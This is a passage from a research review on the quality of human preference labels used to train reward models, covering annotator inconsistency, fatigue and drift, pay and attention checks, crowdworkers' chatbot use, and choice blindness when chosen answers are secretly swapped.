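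In each of the four pairs that were not equivalent, the researchers considered one request worse than the other. Annotators scored that request more than 15 points higher in 106 of 392 cases. These make up 44% of the 240 supposed inconsistencies, even though the annotators had noticed a difference that the researchers also saw. In another 31 cases, annotators scored the worse request more than 15 points lower.

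The three equivalent pairs are a better test:

| Pair | Average scores | Annotators whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless questions about the education of a bank's executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Questions about finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Dangerous requests | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

In the most extreme case, one annotator gave the two equivalent dangerous requests scores of 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that annotators were reacting to the wording rather than the underlying request.

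On the questions about the app, many people's scores changed a lot, but in both directions, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average. On the dangerous requests, the average fell by 15 points, so more annotators would not have removed the effect. Either the wording influenced many people in the same way, or they saw a real difference that the researchers had missed. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the paper acknowledges that independent checks would make the results more convincing.

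These annotators may not have been paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that Li and colleagues had excluded eight people who failed at least one of three attention checks. The remaining annotators also gave clearly harmful requests an average rating of 92 and clearly harmless ones an average of 7. But an annotator who loses attention on one request in ten still has a 73% chance of being alert for all three checks.

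The harmless pair, about executives, is stronger evidence against inattention. Lapses in attention should affect all three pairs, but only 5% of annotators rated the two questions about executives more than 30 points apart. Inattention therefore probably explains no more than about a quarter of the large gaps in the other two pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues also tested reworded requests on 15 new people. About 13% changed their scores by 15 points or more, but that is only two people.

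### Consistency and strictness

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is more than random noise, because less consistent annotators also tend to judge harm more permissively. When they split the PluriHarms annotators into two halves by consistency, the more consistent half gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average. Across annotators, inconsistency and average harm score had a correlation of −0.65.

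For this analysis they used a different measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy. For each annotator and theme, the researchers then calculated

$$\frac{\text{variance of the annotator's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of the annotator's scores}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the annotator's scores for privacy requests vary as much as their scores for requests picked at random. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences. But PluriHarms has both mild and serious requests on the same theme, which a careful annotator should score differently. An annotator who gives 90 to every privacy request would look perfectly consistent by this measure.

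The ratio also makes people who score near the top of the scale look more consistent, because their scores have less room to vary. Dividing by each person's usual variance reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a lenient annotator rates 20 requests on four themes. Three themes each have five serious requests, which the annotator scores 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The fourth has five mild requests, scored 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A strict annotator gives every request 40 points more, capped at 100. The average ratio is 0.36 for the lenient annotator and 0.22 for the strict one, so the strict annotator looks more consistent, although the two never put any two requests in opposite order.

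Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether annotators' backgrounds predicted the ratio. Age, gender, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of its variation, so a developer could not find more consistent annotators by selecting for these traits. The ratio varied much more between themes than between annotators (variances of 0.036 and 0.008), as one would expect if some themes contain a wider range of harm than others.

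The two halves differ by 13.2 points. If a developer filtered out the less consistent half, the average would rise by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

The figure for changed labels is also too high. The researchers simulated majority votes by five annotators, counting a score above 50 as "harmful", and report that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of requests. According to their appendix, removing them changed 17 of 150 labels, or 11.3%. Keeping only the less consistent annotators instead changed 11. The published figure appears to add these two counts together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

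Even those changes may have little to do with consistency. Li and colleagues chose many borderline requests, with 64% from the middle three of their 11 levels of harm, so any stricter group of annotators would push some of them over the cutoff. A better test would compare consistent and inconsistent annotators who are equally strict. Without an independent standard of harm, the stricter labels may be no more accurate than the ones they replace.

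### Asking for the same choice twice

Inconsistent scores don't always produce inconsistent preference labels. If an annotator scores two answers 80 and 60 on Monday, then 60 and 40 on Thursday, both scores have fallen by 20 points but the preferred answer is the same. To test whether preference labels are consistent, researchers need to have the same annotator compare the same two answers again, without secretly swapping the annotator's choice as some experiments do.

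*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their own judgments. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had originally called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but the sample is too small to be confident in that difference. They could also mark the answers as about the same, so some of the 24 mismatches may be ties rather than reversals.

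If each person has a usual choice for every pair and departs from it at random, 68% consistency means making the usual choice 80% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. If errors are independent, two annotators cannot agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves on average. So if Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed with themselves 68% of the time, most of the disagreement behind their 63% agreement rate would come from inconsistency rather than differences in taste. But the 68% rate may not apply to other annotators. OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so if their errors were independent, they must have been more than 68% consistent.

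Annotators can be much more consistent when the question is more specific. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, and their ratings were highly stable when they rated the same pairs again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order. This doesn't show that they would have been equally consistent about which answer was better.

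Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. That many repeats would measure the overall quality of a dataset fairly well. If the true consistency rate were 68%, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. For one annotator with 20 repeats, it would be about 20 points, which is too wide to justify dismissing that annotator.

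They also suggest rewording some items, which requires more care. "Is this response accurate and complete?" adds a second requirement to "Is this response accurate?", so an annotator could answer the two questions differently and still be consistent.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) offers a way to check an annotator's consistency without collecting repeat ratings, by testing whether someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The check is weak for any single set of three, because a person choosing at random passes 75% of the time. A failure may also mean that the annotator changed criteria, for example by judging two pairs on grammar and the third on fluency. OpenAI could not have used this check within its InstructGPT rankings, since a ranked list cannot contain such a contradiction.

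### The effect on reward models

Ghafouri and colleagues warn that reward models may learn non-attitudes as if they were human values. How much damage this does depends on how people choose when they have no opinion. Suppose half the annotators have an opinion about a pair and 80% of them prefer answer A, while the other half choose at random. Answer A then wins 65% of the time, and the gap between the two answers' Bradley–Terry scores falls from 1.39 to 0.62. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly but underestimates the difference. If nobody has an opinion, as with two ordinary greetings, random choices correctly produce a gap of zero. Real damage occurs when people without an opinion share a habit, such as picking the answer on the left.

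Constructed preferences can still be useful, because users also react on the spot to answers they haven't seen before. Annotators' choices can predict those reactions as long as similar considerations come to mind in both situations. The choices become misleading when something about the labelling task, such as the wording of a question, influences most annotators but would not influence users.

Ghafouri and colleagues allow that better statistical models of error could solve the problem, but point out that these models would have to represent systematic effects of wording and task design, which the usual assumption of random noise misses. Developers would still need repeated or reworded items to measure those effects.

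Another objection is that models trained with RLHF work well in practice. Ghafouri and colleagues offer three possible explanations but do not know which is right. The faulty labels may do little harm in ordinary use, models may learn the right patterns despite them, or the human evaluations that make the models look good may share the same faults.

They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency improves a reward model. Testing this would require training reward models on filtered and unfiltered labels, then comparing how well they predict choices that people had made consistently. The annotators who remain after filtering would need to be as strict as the original group. Otherwise, a developer using the PluriHarms ratio could get a more cautious model and mistakenly attribute the added caution to better data.

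## Fatigue and low effort in paid labelling

An annotator who judges the same answer differently on two occasions may be tired or may have stopped trying. Developers use attention checks to catch these annotators, but Ghafouri and colleagues found large changes in scores even among annotators who passed them. Most research on fatigue in paid labelling covers tasks other than comparing model answers, and the largest study is of people who rate search results.

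### Bing's search raters

Microsoft pays outside workers to rate Bing search results. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) looked for effects of tiredness, habit and mood in these ratings. Raters saw a query and a web page, and rated the page bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect. The researchers converted these labels to a scale from 0 to 100, with neighbouring labels 25 points apart.

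These raters had little reason to be careless. They had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and Microsoft kept comparing their scores with those of other raters and specialist auditors. It also paid them by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by rushing.

Raters' scores still drifted within a session, which Thomas and colleagues defined as ending when the rater took a break of more than an hour. Scores rose by an average of 1.09 points per hour and varied less from one page to the next, and each label took 0.16 seconds less than the last. Raters saw pages in random order, so the later pages should have been no better than the earlier ones. The analysis also allowed for some raters being more generous than others.

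Scores rose by 0.013 points per label, a small increase equivalent to one label in 23 moving up a step after an hour. Together, these figures imply that raters completed about 84 labels an hour, or one every 43 seconds. The change in speed is more striking. If every label took 0.16 seconds less than the last, a rater would be 13 seconds faster per label after an hour, a reduction of roughly 30%.

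Thomas and colleagues think the most likely cause is mental fatigue. Practice also makes people faster, but it should not make their scores for different pages more similar. A tired rater may find it easier to assume that a page is adequate than to check its expertise and whether it suits the searcher's country. They also mention that the screen may have made the buttons for good scores easier to click. The drift is good evidence that people changed how they worked, but weaker evidence that their work got worse, because the study did not measure whether labels late in a session were less accurate.

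Time of day had a larger effect than time in the session. Average scores ranged from 3.79 points below the mean in the small hours to 2.71 above it during the day, and the pattern remained when the researchers compared each rater's scores at different times of day. At night the drift also reversed, and people gave lower scores the longer they worked. This counts against the idea that tired raters assume pages are adequate, which should raise scores at any hour. Thomas and colleagues suggest that mood may contribute, because other studies have found that people are more cheerful during the day.

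Events can also shift many raters' labels at once. In April 2021, a daily measure of Bing's quality that usually moved by about 0.1 points fell by almost 1.5. Most of the drop came from raters in a few countries, and the scores returned to normal when Microsoft collected new labels. A major religious festival had begun when the scores fell, and the researchers guess that some raters were tired or hungry, though they never interviewed the raters. The measure used tens of thousands of labels a day, enough to average out almost any random error, so the raters' labels must have shifted in the same direction.

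Raters were also influenced by their first label of the session, an effect called anchoring. After a first label of "bad", later labels were 9% more likely than usual to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". After a first label of "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely to be "perfect". Part of this could come from stable differences in strictness, since a generous rater is more likely both to start with "perfect" and to use it again. But some of it is probably anchoring, because the second label was the most likely to match the first and the effect faded over about ten labels, and a rater's general strictness would not change that quickly.

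### From scores to choices

A preference label records which of two answers an annotator chose, so much of the drift in Bing's scores would leave no trace in it. Suppose that a tired annotator becomes more generous and would give every answer $d$ extra points. The difference between the two answers stays the same:

$$(r_A + d) - (r_B + d) = r_A - r_B$$

The drift matters when annotators score answers separately at different times. Thomas and colleagues warn that a company could rate its old search engine at 3 a.m. and its new one at noon, and mistake the drift for an improvement. A developer who collects scores for two models on different days faces the same problem.

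Other habits of tired people do not cancel. Return to the rice example, where B is the longer, wrong answer, and suppose that alert annotators again choose A 69% of the time. Now suppose they stop reading on 30% of comparisons and follow a habit:

| Habit on 30% of comparisons | Share choosing A | A's score minus B's |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 69% | 0.80 |
| Pick the answer on the left, with sides assigned at random | 63% | 0.55 |
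| Pick the longer answer | 48% | −0.07 |

Random placement turns the habit of choosing the left-hand answer into random error, which narrows A's lead but doesn't reverse it. It doesn't correct the preference for longer answers, because B is longer on either side of the screen. That preference leads the reward model to score B slightly higher, although B is wrong and alert annotators prefer A by more than two to one.

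The Bing study also includes side-by-side choices between two pages of search results, which are closer to preference labels. In one test, Microsoft showed 1,000 untrained raters the same results on a white background and on a neon green background that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. Being on the left added about 0.29 to a page's Bradley–Terry score. Among experienced raters, who gave over 50,000 labels on about 5,000 pairs, the advantage of being on the left was only about 2%.

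Studies of language-model answers have also found little position bias. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in favour of the second answer, the opposite direction from Bing's. Part of this difference may reflect better answers, because stronger models may have written more of the second ones. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of model answers in several languages, researchers repeated 10% of the comparisons with the two answers swapped. People's verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average, so position decided at most one verdict in ten.

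These figures are averages over whole projects, so they don't show whether position matters more as people tire. Thomas and colleagues suspect that order effects are stronger in tired raters, but they did not test this.

Familiarity may also affect annotators' choices. Bing's raters gave a website half a point more each time they saw another of its pages. Annotators who have spent weeks with one model could similarly come to favour it over a new one, which would bias a comparison between the two. If both answers come from the same model, any fondness for its style cancels out.

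### Three annotators and 3,565 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper decline in quality than Bing's slow drift. Three students who were native speakers of Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, labelled 3,565 tweets in that language as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets between March and May.

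Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. This version of kappa is calculated by assuming that two people choosing at random would agree on one tweet in five, so these values mean that the average agreement between two students fell from about 94% to 68%. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4–1.5 tweets in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, mainly because of two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. However, randomly ordered tweets with the dataset's overall mix of labels would produce an average run of about 1.6. Someone who calls more tweets neutral will also have longer runs, even if they read every tweet carefully.

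Speed did not predict agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 in the sixth batch, but most of that drop came early, while agreement was still high. The students spent about as long on tweets they disagreed on as on tweets they agreed on. A developer who checked only for annotators working too fast would therefore have missed the decline in agreement.

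What did predict agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Average agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

Abdulmumin and colleagues argue that people who label a tweet within minutes of each other have similar energy levels and a similar sense of borderline cases. They connect the growing gaps to the university calendar, since tests and deadlines fell during the fifth batch and the seventh overlapped with the end of term. They recommend that annotators work on each batch within a fixed period.

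The effect of label timing is hard to separate from differences between the batches. The average gap between a tweet's first and last label was less than a day in the first two batches but more than 20 days in the seventh. If the early tweets were easier, they would show high agreement and short gaps even if timing had no effect. Neither a tweet's length nor how clearly it was in Setswana predicted agreement, but these don't measure irony or indirect criticism, which the researchers identify as the main difficulty. Comparing tweets with short and long gaps within the same batch would be a better test.

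A more serious possibility is that the students did not work independently. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, three students can label the same tweet within a minute only if they are within about three to seven tweets of each other. They did this for 901 tweets, so they must often have started together and kept pace. The study describes their work as independent, and the software hid each student's labels from the others, but they could still have discussed tweets if they were in the same room.

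The pattern in the table also looks more like cooperation than shared energy levels. Kappa drops from 0.98 to 0.80 once the gap passes one minute, then stays at 0.80 for gaps of up to a day, whereas annotators' energy and sense of where the borderline lies should change gradually over an hour or a day. Agreement of 98% is also hard to believe on this task, because Abdulmumin and colleagues say the line between negative and neutral is often ambiguous.

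This evidence doesn't prove that the students conferred, but if they did, the early kappas were too high and part of the apparent decline came from students starting to work alone. Without the 901 near-simultaneous tweets, the overall kappa is 0.68 instead of 0.76. The study is therefore weak evidence that fatigue caused the decline. It is still good evidence that one kappa for a whole project can hide large changes within it.

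Labels can also change from day to day even when they are steady within a session. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, two annotators marked examples they found annoying. One annotator marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The batches were labelled on different days, and the rate was flat within each.

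### Stable work over months

The best evidence against a general decline comes from Mechanical Turk. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, followed workers who described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's questions and answers. The researchers had expected fatigue to lower quality. They compared the start and end of each person's time on a task, using only people who had completed at least 100 tasks, or between five and seven hours of work:

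| Task | People | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual workers' accuracy changed by only about three percentage points on average, and their accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end with an average error of 3.4%. The researchers measured accuracy against the majority vote of other workers, which could hide a drift that everyone shared. But when they sent 15,000 items to new voters six months later, the majority decision was the same 99.3% of the time.

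These results can be consistent with Bing's. Hata and colleagues measured change over a person's whole time on the job, often weeks, while Thomas and colleagues measured it within a session. Someone who tires every afternoon and recovers every night would show drift in the Bing analysis but not in the long-term one. Mechanical Turk workers can also stop when they like, so tired people may leave before their work gets worse.

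The requirement of 100 tasks excluded about three quarters of the people who described images and about 95% of those who did the other two tasks. The people who remained may have been the ones who tire least. They still supplied between two thirds and 95% of the work, so the stability of their work matters to anyone using the data. Preference labelling can also depend heavily on a few prolific annotators, as it did at Anthropic.

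Averages can also hide individuals who decline sharply. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines labels from 2,571 crowdworkers, each of whom classified 200 small images with ten attention checks mixed in. One worker, who passed six of the ten checks, was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another passed eight, enough to count as attentive, but still declined in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers chose these workers because their accuracy changed clearly, so the examples do not show how common such declines are.

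It is uncertain whether stable quality on image tasks carries over to preference labels. Deciding whether a dog in a picture is catching a frisbee takes seconds, and other people can confirm the answer. Comparing two long answers about food safety requires sustained reading, and an annotator who skims them can still give a plausible label.

### Mistakes and slips

Rest helps only with some kinds of error. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (Pandey, Purohit and colleagues, 2022) borrows a distinction between mistakes and slips from the psychology of accidents. A mistake comes from missing or incorrect knowledge, while a slip happens when someone has the right knowledge but fails to apply it at that moment. Suppose an annotator chooses an answer that says cooked rice keeps for two weeks. This is a mistake if the annotator believes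 the claim, and a slip if they know better but overlook the wrong figure at the end of a long shift.

Mistakes and slips produce the same label but need different remedies. Explanations and examples can correct mistakes, while breaks, reminders and a better order of items can reduce slips. Annotators are also more likely to share mistakes, while slips are more likely to be random unless tired annotators all fall back on the same habit.

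Pandey and colleagues tested how the order of items affects errors. Crowdworkers sorted tweets about hurricanes into categories, including one for people affected by the disaster. In one sequence, two tweets from this category came near the start and a third came last, after more than a dozen tweets from other categories. Of the 44 participants, 32% and 18% misclassified the two early tweets, and 48% misclassified the last one. The difference between the last tweet and the early ones was statistically significant ($p = 0.03$).

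They conclude that the category had faded from workers' memory and that workers need regular reminders of rare categories. Since the long gap also put the tweet at the end of the task, loss of interest could have had the same effect. In the other sequence, they spaced the tweets evenly to see whether workers would learn the category and make fewer mistakes. The error rates were 13%, 25% and 18%, and did not improve significantly. They left workload and stress for future research, so their framework describes how these might cause errors but offers no evidence that they do.

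If the effect of rare categories is real, an annotator who has read fifty accurate answers may be less alert to an invented fact in the next one. Including known bad answers at regular intervals would remind annotators to look for errors and test whether they catch them.

### Distressing material and the rater-state hypothesis

Some annotators spend their days reading about violence, abuse or suicide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that such work changes which answers people prefer. They expect annotators under sustained strain to favour answers that offer only immediate, unconditional comfort over answers that also steer the user towards practical help. The strain might come from earlier work as content moderators or from distressing prompts in the comparison task itself.

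They show with a simple formula why more labels would not remove the effect. Let $p_0$ be the usual probability that an annotator picks the more comforting answer. If strain affects a fraction $f$ of the labels and raises the probability by $\delta$ in those cases, the average becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

In one example, strain affects 20% of labels and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer in those labels, which moves the overall preference for it from 50% to 53%. This raises the comforting answer's Bradley–Terry score by 0.12 relative to the other answer's. Training the language model can then enlarge the effect. If the penalty strength β is 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of the comforting answer over the other by $e^{0.12/0.1}$, or about 3.3.

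The shift remains even if annotators work independently, because they all shift in the same direction. Shared conditions make the shift harder to measure. By the same formula used for the effective number of independent judges, 1,000 annotators in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each team, provide only as much information as about 48 independent people.

All these numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a change in preference annotators. They mainly cite evidence from content moderation, where researchers and journalists have documented strain, low pay and poor support. This evidence makes strain among annotators plausible but doesn't show that strain changes their choices, or in which direction. People who read about suffering all day might instead become numb to it and prefer brisk, practical answers.

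Only one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's five predictions is about annotators' own choices. They predict that annotators' preference for unconditional comfort should grow with exposure to distressing content, but testing this requires data that companies do not publish. The other four predictions are about finished models, which should, for example, be most comforting on prompts about trauma and loneliness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a developer might train a model to behave that way on purpose, so finding such behaviour would be weak evidence about the annotators. A more convincing test would randomly vary how much distressing material annotators read before judging the same pairs of responses.

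### Pay, bonuses and checks

Annotators may also give poor labels because they aren't paid more for careful work. Someone paid a fixed sum per comparison can double their hourly income by spending half as long on each. Hourly pay removes this incentive, but Bing's raters sped up even without the incentive. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among workers who have less training, fewer audits and more reason to hurry.

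Threatening to reject poor work may not make people more careful. Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 workers to stricter or looser standards for accepting their work, and told some of them how they were doing. People worked at about the same level whatever the standard, but those who fell below a strict one tended to leave, which improved the data.

Bonuses may work in a similar way. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 annotators each compared nine pairs of answers, two of which were checks with a known answer. They received a bonus if they got both checks right, and those who did were also more accurate on the other seven pairs. Real comparisons with a known answer separated good annotators from poor ones better than "instructed" checks did. But someone guessing would pass both checks a quarter of the time. The result also shows that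 checks can identify careful people, but not that the bonus made anyone more careful.

Quality checks can remove a substantial part of a dataset. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 (16%) of its 972 main judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour.

Check questions are also difficult to write for matters of taste. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Humans Help LLMs* that comparing annotators with an expert works poorly because honest annotators have different preferences. They propose checking whether annotators agree with their own earlier answers, and basing pay on the result. This avoids penalising unusual tastes, but it could reward the most damaging habits, since an annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading would be perfectly consistent and earn the full bonus.

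The quality of answers also depends on the platform. *An MTurk Crisis?* (Chmielewski and Kucker, 2020) compared answers to psychological surveys on Mechanical Turk before, during and after the summer of 2018. During that summer, and to some extent afterwards, more participants failed validity checks. A common personality questionnaire became less reliable, and well-established findings failed to replicate. Chmielewski and Kucker report that screening out suspicious responses reduced these problems.

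Anthropic later recruited from the same site but chose its regular team more selectively, so the survey results are weak evidence about its annotators. The results do show that the quality of a workforce can fall within months, so checking current work is more reliable than relying on a platform's past record.

### Annotators who use chatbots

Since 2022, workers have been able to save effort by using chatbots. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid people on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical abstract. They trained a program to recognise summaries written by ChatGPT and applied it to 46 summaries from 44 workers. They estimate that workers had used a chatbot for 33–46% of the summaries, but the sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be from 20% to 61%. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in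 crowd work* (2023), a follow-up with 168 people on Prolific, put the share at about a third.

More recent evidence suggests that chatbot use differs greatly between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in the summer of 2025 and suspected chatbot use in under 10% of cases on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk, though they could not tell for certain who had used one. They warn that chatbots can pass ordinary attention checks, so a good score no longer proves that a person read the question. None of their participants used software that fills in a whole survey by itself, but such software has since become widely available.

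The finding that a third of summaries came from chatbots does not show that a third of preference labels do, because these studies involved writing, where a chatbot saves a lot of work. Choosing between two answers takes one click, and an annotator who wants to save time can guess. The temptation to use a chatbot is probably greater when annotators must also explain their choice, because a chatbot can provide both the choice and the explanation.

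Random guesses shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores. Labels from chatbots would instead pass on the preferences and shared errors of a few widely used models, and the developer would unknowingly pay human rates for AI feedback.

### Fatigue in preference labels themselves

There is very little direct evidence of fatigue in preference labels for language models. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports an estimate from 15 professional annotators, divided into three groups of five. One group picked the better answer, another used a five-point scale, and the last used sliders to record support for and opposition to each answer. Quality fell by 0.08 per hour in the first group, 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the slider group, whose method Du had designed.

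These figures are hard to interpret because Du does not define "quality" in this measurement or state how long the sessions were. Du also gives no margin of error, and in a group of five, one person who tires quickly could account for much of the difference. The slider group was the fastest, at 38 seconds per comparison against 45 for a simple choice, which is surprising because the slider requires more input. Du suggests that people find it less tiring to record their uncertainty than to force a decision.

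Another study, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), monitored fatigue but did not measure its effect on the labels. Seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories, of about 450 words per story, on six qualities. Their median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, so the task took each person roughly two to seven hours. The paper reports that their pace stayed stable and that four of the seven felt no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought tiredness would have changed their labels and two said "maybe".

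A stable pace is only mildly reassuring, since speed had no clear link with agreement among the Setswana annotators. Response times are also hard to interpret in preference data. *ResponseRank* found that they were only weakly related to how strongly annotators agreed on a winner, and that most of this relationship came from answer length, since longer answers take longer to read.

No study has reliably established how much fatigue changes preference labels. Researchers could find out by giving the same pairs of answers to some annotators early in a session and to others late, randomizing which answer appears on the left. They could then check whether the late group chose the left or longer answer more often, and whether it missed more factual errors. Detecting a rise from 50% to 53% in choices of the longer answer would take about 4,300 labels from each part of the session, or somewhat more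 to allow for differences between annotators. Large developers collect far more labels than that, and those that recorded the time of each label could start with their existing data.

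## Annotators who do not notice that their choice was swapped

Some projects ask annotators to explain a choice after making it, or to confirm earlier choices. Either step could catch mistakes, but only if annotators report that the choice on the screen is not the one they meant to make. Experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice such a mismatch, suggest that annotators often won't report it.

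### Faces and moral opinions

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

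Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including people who claimed afterwards to have noticed brought the total to no more than 26%. People gave reasons for the swapped photographs as confidently, and in as much detail, as for the ones they had chosen. Some reasons fitted only the swapped face, and others fitted only the original. For example, someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled.

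The effect also occurs with written opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two of each participant's answers on a survey of moral views. They report that 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and that participants often argued for the opposite of what they had just written.

### Swapped answers from a language model

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to preference labelling. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset. After choosing in ten of the comparisons, participants saw a new page with only one answer, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and were asked to justify the choice. On four of these ten pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

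Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). All the objections came from 11 of the 50 participants. The interval treats the swaps as independent, although each person contributed four. Allowing for this widens the margin of error from about four percentage points to five or six, which hardly affects the result.

One pair of answers explained why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose the answer about Venus, which shines in the morning sky and came to be associated with the Devil. The next page showed the other answer instead, in which Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this muddled answer as "specific and accurate" and cited the remark about brightness.

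Many participants may not have cared much which answer won. Their choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Someone who finds two answers about equally good has little reason to object to a swap. Wu does not report how strongly participants preferred their choices, so we don't know whether they would also accept a swap in the rice example, where one answer could make someone ill.

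### What the justifications refer to

Wu also sorted the 200 justifications by the answer they seemed to describe:

| Justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Fits the original answer | 69 | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus that only the original contained |
| Fits the swapped answer | 42 | 21% | Praises a list of steps that only the swapped answer contained |
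| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The clear cases of people defending an answer they had rejected are therefore the 42 in the third row, about a fifth of all swaps. The 69 justifications that fit the original answer suggest that people had some memory of their real choice. Wu interprets them as implicit detection of the swap, but the participants may simply have written from memory without reading the page, since they had no reason to doubt it.

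The sorting relied largely on language models. Two models identified the objections and agreed perfectly, which is believable for an easy task. Deciding which answer a justification describes is harder. Four models did this first, followed by a manual check. Three other models then reviewed only the justifications assigned to the swapped answer and reclassified 13 of them. Participants also wrote about 300 justifications for unswapped choices. Sorting those the same way would have shown how often the models match a justification to the wrong answer, but Wu reports no such test.

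Taken at face value, the table gives an estimate of how often written justifications would reveal a wrongly stored choice. Suppose a platform stores the wrong choice, displays it and asks for a reason, and a reviewer later compares each reason with both answers. The reviewer would find an objection, or a reason that fits the other answer, in 87 of 200 cases (44%). In 42 cases the reason would wrongly support the stored choice, and in 71 it would be no help. A developer who looked only for explicit objections would catch 9% of the errors. Length and writing time would not help, because justifications for unreported swaps were much like genuine ones in both respects.

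A fault that affects many labels is easier to find. In the study, 22% of participants objected at least once in four swaps, so if ten such annotators each saw four swaps, there is about a 92% chance that at least one would object. Wu mentions one such fault, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

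### Annotators who notice and say nothing

Wu counted participants as detecting a swap only if they explicitly wrote that the answer was not the one they had selected. By a looser standard, 40% of participants showed some awareness of a swap, which matches the 11 who objected plus the nine who described it only in the final questionnaire.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that people who seem not to notice a swap have often noticed it but not said so. They ran two experiments with 64 people in total, one with colour photographs and one with faces, and swapped eight of each person's 30 choices. Participants reported more than half of the swaps aloud. The researchers then told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. Of the swaps they had not reported, participants identified 115 of 138 in the photograph experiment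 and 20 of 68 in the face experiment, or 65.5% overall. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, as pupils do when people are surprised.

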